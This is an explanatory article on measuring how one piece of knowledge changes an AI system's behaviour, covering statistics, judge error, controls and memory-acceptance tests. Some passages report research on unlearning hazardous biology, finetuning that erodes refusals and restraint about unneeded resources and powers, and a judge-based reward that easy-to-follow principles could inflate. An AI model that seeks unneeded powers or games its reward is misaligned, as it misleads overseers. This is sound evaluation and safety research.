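# Testing a model's behaviour with and without a piece of knowledge

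## What does it mean to test a system with and without a piece of knowledge?

An AI system's answers depend partly on particular pieces of knowledge, such as a company rule or a fact about the world. A developer can find out how much one piece matters by asking the same questions of two versions of the system that differ only in that piece, then comparing the answers. Researchers use such comparisons to study what AI models memorize from their training and to check whether a model has lost private or dangerous material. The comparisons can also help people who maintain an AI product decide whether to add a new piece of knowledge or remove an old one.

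In an invented example, a clothes shop runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that chats with customers and can pay out refunds by itself. A staff member proposes giving it a note that says "Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval." The note is the *candidate item*, the piece of knowledge the shop is considering adding or removing. The current system is the *baseline version*, and a copy with the note added is the *changed version*. The staff ask both versions four questions.

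| Question | Baseline version (no note) | Changed version (with the note) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Does a $250 refund need anyone's approval?" | "No, I can do that for you now." | "Yes, a manager has to approve it." |
| Implied: "My $340 coat doesn't fit. I'd like my money back." | Pays the refund | Passes the request to a manager |
| Related: "Can I swap my $340 coat for a larger size?" | Arranges the exchange | Passes the request to a manager |
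| Unrelated: "How long does delivery take?" | "Three days." | "Three days." |

The second row shows the effect the note was meant to have. The third shows an unexpected one, because the note covers refunds but the changed version also delays an exchange. If the staff had asked only the direct question, they would have learned little more than that the agent can repeat the note.

### The parts of the system

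The shop's agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text of its own. The agent also includes other software, such as the chat window and the tool that pays refunds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, distinguishes between a model and a system in this way, and its glossary covers most of the other basic terms. A model's *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly its nodes act on one another, and training adjusts them repeatedly. *Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of data. *Finetuning* is further training on additional data, usually to adapt the model to a particular purpose.

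In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed. The *prompt*, the input that the model processes to produce its answer, changes from one conversation to the next. It contains the customer's message and usually standing instructions from the developer. It can also contain text that the software has just looked up in an outside source, such as a company database. Engineers call this lookup *retrieval*.

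### Putting a number on the difference

Call the system S and the candidate item k. Let B be a score for behaviour over a stated set of prompts. The *behavioural difference* that k makes is then

D(k) = E[B(S with k)] − E[B(S without k)]

where E is the expected value, the average over the prompts and over the randomness in the model's answers. In the shop, B might be 1 when the agent brings in a manager and 0 when it doesn't. Over the four questions in the table the version with the note scores 3/4 and the version without it scores 0, so D(k) is 0.75. For an addition, this is the changed version's score minus the baseline version's. When the change is a removal, the version without k is the changed one, and changed minus baseline comes out with the opposite sign.

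Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the same subtraction to single training documents. Their B is the model's accuracy at predicting each next piece of a document's text, and they took the average accuracy of models trained with the document minus that of models trained without it. They note that some counterfactuals, such as the treatment a patient didn't get, may be impossible to test directly. With software a developer can simply build both versions. (One pair of trained models still gives a noisy answer, as *TRAP* (2026) points out, and a note brings its wording along with its content, a confusion that *Compared to What?* (2026) examines.)

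In their results, a soup recipe scored 0.58, while a notice about stock options, one of many that differed in little more than the company's name, scored below 0.04. Leaving out one copy changes little when near-copies remain. D(k) therefore measures what k adds to everything else the system already has. If the shop's agent already looks up a handbook that contains the refund rule, the new note may score close to zero even if the rule is important.

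### Why the choice of prompts matters

Suppose the shop scores both versions on 100 ordinary customer messages, of which two ask for refunds above $200 and none asks for an expensive exchange. D(k) is then 0.02. If every message asked for a refund above $200, it would be 1. Both figures are correct, as is the 0.75 above, but readers can't interpret any of them without knowing which prompts were used.

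A real case comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a *benchmark*, meaning a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. It tests customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline, with another language model playing the customer, and counts a task as solved when the database ends up in the one correct state. In one experiment, the researchers deleted the company's policy document from the prompt. The success rate of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The retail rules were close to common sense, so the agent mostly did the right thing without them. The airline rules included details it couldn't guess, such as the baggage allowance for each membership tier.

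The older GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points on the airline tasks, from a starting score of 10.8%. *τ-bench* attributes this to the model's inability to handle complicated rules. So a small D(k) can mean that the system would have behaved the same way without k, or that it couldn't use k when it had it. The score with k helps to distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to report both scores and not just the difference.

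The choice of prompts matters just as much when knowledge has been removed. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with a copy that had gone through *unlearning*, a change to a trained model meant to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge. The target was Harry Potter. One language model read pairs of answers from the two versions and proposed a difference between them. A second model, given only that proposed difference, then tried to tell which version had written each of a fresh set of answers. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 proposed differences passed this test. On prompts that asked for completions, often about particular people or things, about 10 of 50 passed. They showed that the changed version more often left blanks or got facts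 wrong. These effects were mild, but an auditor who used only the first set of prompts would have missed them.

The second model in that procedure is a *judge*, a language model that scores other models' answers. Judges are common because free text is hard to mark by rule. Pope and colleagues treat theirs as a noisy measuring device whose verdicts need statistical checks. The alternative is a simpler B, which can hide differences in behaviour. In the same paper, they tested a model after ten small edits to its stored facts. Its answers to the personality prompts hardly changed when measured by the probability of "yes" against "no", but when the prompts called for free answers, an average of 41 out of 135 proposed differences held up.

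Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, define a nearly identical quantity, the "knowledge-delta", as the score before a change minus the score after it, so a loss is positive. They tested eight methods for unlearning weapons-related biology. Scores fell sharply on the original benchmark's questions but much less on new questions about the same topics, so the apparent loss depended on the question set.

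### Four places where knowledge can sit

The formula does not specify what "with k" means in practice. A system's *knowledge base* is whatever it draws its knowledge from, and an item of knowledge can be in a written store, the prompt, the weights or the training data.

A written store is a collection of entries outside the model that the software searches as needed. Adding k means writing an entry, and removing it means deleting one. The test takes about as much computation as running the prompts twice. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes such a trial on 26 tasks, with three runs for each set-up and the store emptied each time so that nothing carried over. Without any retraining, the agent solved 46.2% of the tasks with no written policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. One policy stated what the agent could not do. With that policy in place, the agent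 declined questions to which it had previously responded by asking for irrelevant identification numbers.

The developer can put k directly into the prompt. This is the easiest change to reverse, since the next conversation can start without it. Trials are again inexpensive. *τ-bench* reported a cost of about 60 cents per retail task in 2024 for the agent and the simulated customer together. But the added text costs money on every call because the model has to process it each time. In *τ-bench*, lengthy standing instructions accounted for most of the agent's cost.

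To put k into the weights, someone has to change the model itself. Anthropic has compared stating a fact in the prompt with two ways of doing this. *Knowledge editing*, in the narrow sense, alters the weights locally so that the model holds a chosen fact. *Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model further on many generated documents that all take the fact to be true. Either way, the test needs a second set of weights before it can start. Reversing the change is simple only for a developer who kept the old weights, and restoring them also discards whatever the model learned afterwards. Removing only k is much harder. Finetuning alters the same weights that hold the model's other knowledge and skills, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) stresses, whereas a filter outside the model can sometimes be removed without retraining.

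Running the test by changing the training data takes the most computation, because the developer must train one model with k in the data and another without it. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents. They made this practical by using the same 400 models to score every document in a dataset. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several larger models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on the full data and some on data without documents that touched on dangerous biology. Filtering the documents took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so almost all the computation for the comparison went into training the extra models. Reversing a choice about what to leave out of the data means training another model.

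The same piece of knowledge can have different effects depending on whether it is in the prompt or in the model's weights. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reports success rates on *τ-bench* for Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. With the policy in the prompt, the rate was 26.96%. Plain finetuning on successful examples, meant to move the policy into the weights, gave a slightly lower rate of 23.48%. A fuller method that added training text generated from an analysis of the policy gave a slightly higher rate of 28.70%.

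### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Without k" is also ambiguous. Suppose the shop has had its refund rule for years and trained the agent on the staff handbook and old chats, so the rule is now stored in the agent's weights.

To find out what the agent would do if it had never learned the rule, the developer trains it again from the start, leaving out the handbook page and every chat in which staff applied the rule. The retrained agent answers that a $250 refund needs no approval, and it refunds the $340 coat immediately.

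Now suppose the developer finetunes the trained agent until it stops stating the rule. It answers the direct question with "I have no information about that," but it still sends the coat to a manager, because the finetuning targeted statements of the rule and left the habit in place.

Finally, the developer can put the note in the prompt of the agent that never learned the rule. That agent then states the rule correctly and passes the coat to a manager. The direct question has now produced three different answers, but only the agent that had neither learned the rule nor been given the note handled the coat differently from the others.

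These gaps also appear outside examples about invented shops. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked the dangerous biology but could use it once it appeared in the prompt. Testing a model that never learned something therefore tells a developer little about how it will behave when given that information, and a search tool may give it a good deal. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a gap between removing knowledge and never having learned it, using the example of a model trained on someone else's worked mathematical solutions without permission. Further training could make the model refuse the problems in that collection while it kept the general skill it had gained from them. A test that counts refusals would record this as a success, even though a model that had never seen the solutions might lack the skill.

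Even a model that never saw a particular record in training may still output the information in it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of a phone number deleted from the training data, which a model may still generate if it has seen plenty of other phone numbers. Yoon and colleagues add that a retrained model may give the supposedly deleted answer because the same information appears elsewhere in its data.

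The question to ask depends on the decision being made. Someone who wants the influence of their data removed is asking about a model that never learned it, so the reference is a model retrained on the remaining data. A company that only needs its product to stop stating something can test the altered product directly. The shop with its new note is asking what the agent does when given the note, which takes the least work of the three to answer.

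### Why the test comes first

To *commit* a change is to make it lasting, so that later users and later training inherit it. The case for testing a written entry beforehand is modest, because the entry can be removed. The shop could add the note, watch the agent for a week, and delete the note if a backlog of exchanges builds up for the manager. Some customers would have been annoyed, but the agent could go back to its old behaviour.

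Knowledge that a model learned in training is hard to remove. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that an operator can find and delete an entry in a database, but no one can cleanly locate and delete a single training example in a model's weights. The dependable way to exclude the example is to train a new model without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer who tests only after training a model on new knowledge may also have no baseline to compare it with, unless someone saved a copy of the earlier version.

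Even the expensive remedy is unavailable once a developer publishes a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a warning from the previous edition of the safety report that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a model once the public can download its weights.

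## How must the comparison be set up for its result to be trusted?

A developer facing a change that is hard to undo needs to know whether the candidate item caused the difference in the scores. Even two runs of an unchanged system rarely give identical results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this variation by running 40 model set-ups twice each on the same 180 questions, which test whether a model turns down resources and powers it doesn't need. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between two runs of the same set-up. Kaplan also calculated a 95% interval for each difference, using a method whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. The true difference was always zero, and 2 of the 40 intervals missed it, as expected by chance. Kaplan calls this a null test. For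 the shop, it means running the baseline version twice before looking at the changed one.

### Where false differences come from

A language model usually chooses each next piece of text partly at random, so the same customer message may lead to a refund in one run and a manager in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. Wang separates it from data noise, which arises because the test contains these questions and not others that would have served equally well. The two add up:

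total variance = variance between questions in their average scores + average variance between repeated answers to one question

Asking every question several times and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise, and asking more questions reduces the effect of data noise. Some developers instead fix the *random seed*, the number the software uses to generate its random choices, but Wang considers this brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. The changed version has different weights or a different prompt, so using the same seed doesn't hold its answers steady.

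Training involves random choices too, such as the order of the examples. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seeds. These pairs showed significant differences more often than expected by chance on one benchmark and less often on another. A developer who changes the weights or the training data should therefore train several copies of each version, then check that the gap between versions exceeds the gaps between copies of the same version. Hardware can also affect scores. Kaplan's scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so both versions should run side by side on the same server.

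The length and format of the prompt can also change answers. *Compared to What?* reworded medical cases while trying to preserve their meaning, then asked a small model whether each patient could manage at home. Changing 5% of the text flipped 6% of the answers, and changing 60% flipped 14%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone moved accuracy by 76 points. The remedy is to give both versions prompts of the same length and layout, and to repeat the test with several wordings.

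### When the judge makes mistakes

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge model by two numbers. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it marks correct. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge will on average report

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

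A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 gives a score of 60% to a system that is right 50% of the time and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time, so the true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. The judge's constant error cancels in the comparison, but the judge still multiplies the true difference by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.6 here. The formula therefore only partly supports Kaplan's argument that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change.

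The judge's errors distort the comparison more when they differ between the two versions. Suppose both versions of the shop's agent handle 70% of messages correctly, but the changed version cites store policy in its replies, which leads the judge to accept more of its wrong answers. If specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 for that version alone, its score rises from 72% to 75%, even though it still handles only 70% of messages correctly.

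Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion when comparing two models on biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Two versions of one system will usually be more similar than these models are, but a developer still has to check whether the judge treats both versions alike.

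The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from each version, estimate q₁ and q₀ separately for each, and turn the formula round:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

This gives the shop 70% for both versions. The labelled sample adds uncertainty, which the interval has to include. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting an interval narrower than 10 points took about 200 labelled answers. They show that a developer can reuse such labels elsewhere if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. The judge's errors on Fiedler's biology questions did not meet that condition. The correction was also too imprecise there to be useful for Gemma, because q₁ + q₀ − 1 was only 0.09 and dividing by it produced an interval from −64 to +53 points. An alternative method that relies more on the human labels got the direction right but put the gap at 14.9 points. Fiedler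 advises making a weaker claim when the judge is this poor. A fixed scoring rule, such as τ-bench's check of the final database, avoids the problem where the task allows one.

A judge can give the same labels each time and still be wrong. When Kaplan's judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and Kaplan concluded that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. Messing compared three judges on replies to safety prompts and found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. The two results are compatible because Kaplan measured whether one judge repeats itself, while Messing measured whether different judges agree. Adding test questions doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of judge, because the same judge marks them all. In Messing's safety and political applications, the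 usual standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) were 53–70% too small. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find where the variance lies, then averaging over several judges and wordings. In the safety test, using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

### Controls that isolate the content

Even a precisely measured effect can be attributed to the wrong cause. A *placebo change* helps check for this by using the same method and the same amount of material as the real change, but with irrelevant or neutral content. For example, the shop might add "Parcels over 20 pounds need a double-walled box." Subtracting the score with this note from the score with the real one shows what the refund rule contributes beyond the effect of any extra sentence.

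Neutral content is hard to find. In one experiment, Kaplan replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, and most of the model's answers were then about the trip. Repeated dots worked better as a neutral replacement.

The size of the placebo matters too. One placebo in *Compared to What?* added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Rewriting cases in colourful language flipped the small model's answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than adding that sentence did, but only 17 points more often than a neutral rewording closer in size to the colourful one. For a larger model, the same change of placebo reduced the difference from 10 points to 2.

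When the candidate item is false or harmful, a useful control is true material added by the same method. Kaplan finetuned one copy of a small Qwen model on subtly harmful answers to 6,000 medical questions, and another on correct answers to the same questions. When answering without step-by-step reasoning, the copy trained on correct answers had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 points lower than the original model's. A developer who compared the copy trained on harmful answers only with the original might have blamed those answers for all of its lost refusals. But on the questions about unneeded resources and powers, training on correct answers did not lower the score, and the copy trained on harmful answers scored 43 points below the copy trained on correct ones, so that loss can be attributed to the harmful content.

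Researchers had added facts to earlier language models, seen their scores rise on other tasks, and credited the facts. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation with a similar control in *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter*. They trained one copy of BERT, an early model from Google, on Wikipedia text, and another on text in which they had swapped names in 93% of the paragraphs, so that Bill Gates might run Apple. The second copy scored 11.62 on a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, compared with 28.18 for the first, which shows that it had learned the false content. On most other tasks, however, swapping the names changed scores less than changing the random seed did. They found the same with two other ways of adding facts, except on one benchmark that shared its source with the added facts. The correctness of the facts therefore couldn't explain most of the earlier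 gains. These were small models that the researchers finetuned again for each task, so the result is weak evidence about today's models, which answer without that step.

A paraphrase baseline tests whether a change in meaning affects a model's answers more than a change in wording does. *Compared to What?* used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. In a model with 8 billion weights, swapping the gender flipped 14.9% of the answers, while rewording one sentence, with a similar share of the text changed, flipped 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% is not evidence of bias on its own. In a model with 70 billion weights, swapping the gender flipped slightly more answers than rewording did, 7.4% against 6.0%.

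The comparison needs to account for the effect of rewording as well as random sampling. In a further experiment on medical cases, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated answers, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of rewording. To check that their method could detect a real effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed 87% of its answers.

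An effect may be real even if it is no larger than the effect of rewording. A paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which makes the test too strict, and counting how often answers flip ignores the direction of the flips. When the researchers swapped the gender in short biographies and asked the model whether each person was a professor or a nurse, flips exceeded the baseline by less than one point. But the model's probabilities shifted consistently towards "nurse" when the person became a woman.

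### Counting gains and losses

Direction also matters when each task has a pass or a fail. Suppose the shop runs both versions on the same 400 tasks. The baseline version passes 280 and the changed version 288. Behind those totals, the changed version gained 20 tasks that the baseline failed and lost 12 that it passed. With n tasks, g gains and l losses,

difference = (g − l) / n = 8 / 400 = 2.0 points

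standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n = √31.84 / 400 ≈ 1.4 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.8 to +4.8 points. This includes zero, so the shop can't yet tell whether the note helps. A fair coin tossed 32 times would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12 about 22% of the time.

Someone who saw only the averages, 70% and 72%, would have to treat the two sets of results as unrelated. The standard error would then be 3.2 points, and matching the precision of the paired comparison would take about five times as many tasks. The averages also hide how much behaviour changed. All three cases below have the same pair of averages:

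| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | +0.6 to +3.4 |
| 20 | 12 | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.8 to +4.8 |
| 108 | 100 | 2.0 | 3.6 | −5.1 to +9.1 |

The staff can also read the 12 lost tasks. If ten of them are exchanges of expensive coats, the note has a side effect that an average would not show. If the tasks have nothing in common, chance is a more likely cause, and running the baseline again will show how many results switch when nothing has changed.

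Repeating each task reduces that switching. Wang estimates that on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, by 8 points in a paired one, and by 2–4 points in a paired one that averages over repeated answers.

Pairing works only if both totals include the same tasks. Some of Kaplan's models ran out of space while reasoning and never answered, and discarding those attempts seems to have hidden part of the change. Scores that count only successful edits to a model's facts have a similar flaw.

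The calculation also assumes that the 400 tasks are independent. If the shop wrote 100 cases in four wordings each, it has less evidence than 400 independent tasks would provide. In Kaplan's data, such overlap multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, warns that standard errors can more than triple when they account for related answers. Treating each case, with all its wordings, as one unit corrects for this.

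*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The shop wants to know the second, because its future customers won't send the same 400 messages. According to NIST, common ways of reporting benchmark results can confuse the two or misstate the uncertainty.

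### Finding no difference and showing that it is small

An interval from −0.8 to +4.8 includes zero, so the shop has found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that there is none, because a short or noisy test will usually miss a difference even if it exists. Kaplan therefore reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the shop this is about 4 points, and detecting a change half that size would take four times as many tasks.

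To claim that the difference is smaller than a stated margin, the shop needs an equivalence test. It chooses a margin m before seeing the results, then tests two hypotheses, each at the 5% level, that the true difference is −m or lower and that it is +m or higher. If it can reject both, the difference lies within the margin. Checking whether the 90% interval fits between −m and +m gives the same answer. The shop's 90% interval runs from −0.3 to +4.3 points, so it passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3. If the shop only wants to know that the note does no harm, it needs only the lower end of the interval, which rules out a loss of more than 1 point.

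Cao and colleagues found no significant difference for BERT on either question answering or extracting relations between names, but the evidence that false facts made little difference is much stronger for question answering. The averages and spreads they report over five seeds imply a 90% interval of about −0.2 to +0.2 points for question answering and −0.8 to +1.2 for relation extraction.

A finding that two models perform equally well holds only for the set-up that produced it. When Kaplan's Qwen model reasoned before answering, a copy trained on 75% harmful advice scored within 3 points of the copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same copy scored 30 points lower.

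### Testing many candidates

If the shop accepts a note whenever the 95% interval lies entirely above zero, a useless note passes 2.5% of the time. If staff members, or an agent that proposes its own memory entries, submit 100 useless notes, the shop should expect to accept two or three. The chance of accepting at least one is about 92% if the tests are independent. If 10 of the 100 notes are useful and the test detects each with 80% probability, the shop will accept about eight useful notes and two useless ones. About a fifth of the accepted notes will then be useless, even though the test accepts only 2.5% of useless notes.

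The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 100 candidates and a standard error of 1.4 points, a note would have to gain 4.9 points instead of 2.8 to pass. This higher threshold keeps the chance of any false acceptance at or below 2.5%, but a note with a true gain of 4 points would pass only about a quarter of the time.

The same correction applies when a developer tests one change on many behaviours. *Compared to What?* re-examined an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical cases and found that only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after the paraphrase baseline and this correction. *evalci* describes a public ranking of models in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

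A less wasteful approach is to screen all the candidates on one set of tasks, then use new tasks to retest the few that pass. Kaplan, for example, tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for the two that had shifted most clearly. On questions about unneeded resources and powers, the drop was about 18 points in the first run and 12 in the second. Some shrinkage is normal, because the largest of many results tend to be ones that chance has inflated.

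## How is a new entry tested before it joins a knowledge base or agent memory?

People tested new entries before committing them long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, expert systems reasoned from if-then rules supplied by human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, diagnosed bacterial infections. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program Randall Davis designed to help doctors correct MYCIN's rules. When a doctor disagreed with a conclusion, TEIRESIAS traced the rules behind it and asked the doctor to change a faulty rule or supply a missing one. It compared the new rule with existing rules on the same subject and pointed out conditions that such rules usually contained. Then it reran the case to check whether the conclusion had changed.

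A rule that fixes one case can cause errors in others. *Using Empirical Analysis to Refine Expert System Knowledge Bases* (Politakis and Weiss, 1984) describes SEEK, a program that checked for this when refining rules for diagnosing rheumatic diseases. SEEK had a library of past cases with the specialists' diagnoses. If a rule that required a certain number of major and minor findings kept missing patients who had the disease, SEEK might suggest requiring one fewer minor finding. It then ran the altered rules on the whole library and showed how many cases of each disease the system got right before and after. Loosening the rule for one disease could make the system get more cases of that disease right but fewer cases of a similar one. The specialist compared the counts and decided whether to keep the change.

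### The replay procedure

Agents built on language models now write many entries themselves, often by reviewing their own failures, and a program makes the decision that SEEK left to a specialist. Miao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *KARMA*, describe such a system for an advertising agent at Alibaba. The agent looks up a merchant's data and recommends raising or lowering a budget, raising or lowering a bid for advertising space, or adding or dropping an advertised item. Its knowledge base is a directory of six text modules, including descriptions of the advertising products and a numbered list of rules of thumb. One round of KARMA goes as follows:

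1. The agent works through 80 training cases, and the program saves a copy of the whole directory.
2. One language model compares the successes with the failures and proposes changes. Another makes up to three edits, which together form the candidate item.
3. The agent, with the same weights and code as before, works through 160 validation cases that played no part in writing the edits.
4. The program subtracts the score of the old directory on those 160 cases from the score of the new one.
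5. If the gain is at least 0.01, the new directory stays. Otherwise the program restores the saved copy.

The correct answer in each case is what the merchant actually did. The agent earns half a mark for the right kind of change and the other half if the direction is also right. Raising the score by 0.01 on 160 cases therefore takes a net gain of two full marks. The program stores the old directory's score and reuses it, so it doesn't have to rerun the baseline each round.

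Miao and colleagues ran six rounds in each of 18 settings (six product categories with each of three models). They then scored the first and last directories on another 160 cases per category, which they had not used to make or accept edits. The average score on these hold-out cases rose from 30.2 to 39.2 out of 100. The average gain on the validation cases was only slightly larger (9.4 points against 9.0), so most of what passed the test was useful on new cases.

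Two of the 18 settings got worse on the hold-out cases, both with Moonshot's Kimi-K3. For car products, it gained 5.0 points on the validation cases but lost 3.1 on the hold-out cases. For electronics, it gained 2.8 and lost 1.9. The researchers also tested three other methods of writing the edits, each in two categories, with the same acceptance rule. All six results improved on the validation cases, but two were worse than the starting knowledge on the hold-out cases.

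The KARMA researchers ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes, on the evidence behind the edits. The full system gained 16.7 points on average over three categories, compared with 8.2 without the successful cases and 6.6 without the failed ones. A model that sees only failures can write a rule that repairs them but breaks decisions that were already right. The researchers also varied the acceptance threshold between 0.005 and 0.02, and five of six alternative settings gave the same gains as 0.01. They did not run the system with every edit accepted, so how much the acceptance test contributes remains unknown. The test did block some bad edits. In the worst case, Kimi-K3 deleted two rules and rewrote a third, and the validation score fell from 41.3 to 34.4 before the program restored the old directory.

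### Four acceptance rules

KARMA compares a candidate with the knowledge the agent already has. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *UPLIFTMEM*, compare it with no memory at all. After their agent finishes a task, a language model turns the record into a short piece of advice. The agent repeats the same task with only that advice in its prompt. The program accepts the advice if

U(task with the memory alone) − U(task with no memory) > 0

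where U rewards success and adds a bonus for finishing cheaply. Advice that merely shortens a success can therefore pass. If the advice fails, the language model may revise it up to three times.

An example in the paper shows why the test measures success rather than relevance. An agent looking for a waterproof backpack under $60 buys a suitable one for $49 when it has no memory. With a stored recommendation for waterproof backpacks, it buys one for $89. The recommendation is relevant, but it leads the agent to exceed the budget.

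With a small Qwen model, the full system solved 76.9% of familiar household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, compared with 43.1% for an agent without memory. Preventing the system from writing new memories during training lowered the score by 7.6 points, or by 4.3 points with a larger model. That ablation removes both the new entries and the test for admitting them, so it doesn't isolate the test's effect. The paper also describes a separate model trained to choose which memories to retrieve together, since entries can interact.

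Outperforming an agent with no memory is weak evidence that a new entry is useful. Retrieving memories at random raised the larger model's success on the same household tasks from 57.1% with no memory to 65.0%. A new entry could therefore improve results without containing anything specific to the task, perhaps because any record of a household task shows the agent what a sensible action looks like. A placebo entry of the same length would be a fairer comparison, but none of the acceptance rules in this section uses one.

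*MIRA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the loosest threshold for accepting a change to memory. Its model answers questions about medical images, and its memory is a page of diagnostic principles in the prompt. During training, a language model reads batches of recent failures and suggests edits to the page. The trainer then freezes the weights, runs the model on a validation set with the old page and with the new one, and keeps the new page if it raises the model's average reward by any amount.

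The one accepted update that the paper prints in full raised the average from 1.3813 to 1.3844, on a scale from 0 to 2. In a validation set of 1,000 questions, two or three more correct answers would produce that difference. The update gave the model four new instructions at once: to identify the type of image first, to answer at the level of detail requested, to name only features that are directly visible, and to check the form of the answer before finishing. All four are sensible, but a gain of 0.0031 is weak evidence that they help, and it can't show which of them does.

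In MIRA's comparison, changing the page also changes how answers are scored, because part of the reward for a correct answer comes from judge models that check, among other things, whether the reasoning follows the principles on the page. A page of easy-to-follow principles could therefore score higher without producing more correct answers. Comparing the two pages on correctness alone would avoid this. The finished memory does seem to help, since adding it to the training raised average accuracy over nine medical benchmarks from 62.7% to 64.7%. But this ablation, too, tests the memory as a whole and not the rule for admitting edits.

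Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, refine an agent's memory using different rules depending on how the last attempt went. The memory holds step-by-step records of earlier tasks. While the agent works, the program estimates which parts of a record the agent uses by tracking *attention*, the weights inside a language model that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one.

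After a failure, a language model rewrites the part of the entry that misled the agent or that the agent overlooked. The agent tries the task again, and the rewrite stays if the agent now succeeds or its reward rises by more than a threshold (0.3 on two of the three benchmarks). The process allows up to three attempts, or two on shopping tasks. After a success, the language model shortens the entry by cutting parts that look redundant and that the agent barely used. The cut stays only if the agent succeeds again, and there is no second attempt. Allowing fewer attempts after a success makes sense because a bad edit does more harm to an entry that already works.

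On ALFWorld, refining the records raised one model's success rate from 70.9% to 81.3%. Rewriting them without the attention data raised it to 77.6%, so most of the gain came from rewriting alone. On a set of science tasks, the results were 67.7% with the original records, 68.0% after rewriting without the attention data and 77.2% after rewriting with it, so almost all of the gain depended on the attention data.

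| System | Replayed tasks | Compared with | The candidate stays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARMA | 160 separate cases | Current knowledge | The score rises by at least 0.01 |
| UpliftMem | The task that produced it | No memory | The score is higher at all |
| MIRA | A separate validation set | Current memory | The average reward is higher at all |
| Attention-guided, after a failure | The same task, up to three attempts | The failed attempt | The agent succeeds, or its reward rises by more than the threshold |
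| Attention-guided, after a success | The same task, one attempt | The successful attempt | The agent still succeeds |

### True entries and useful entries

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests only whether an entry is true, which none of the previous rules test. Before a fact enters an agent's memory, the program shows a language model the fact and the passage it came from, and prompts it five times to rate how strongly the passage supports the fact, from 0 to 1. The program adds the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7.

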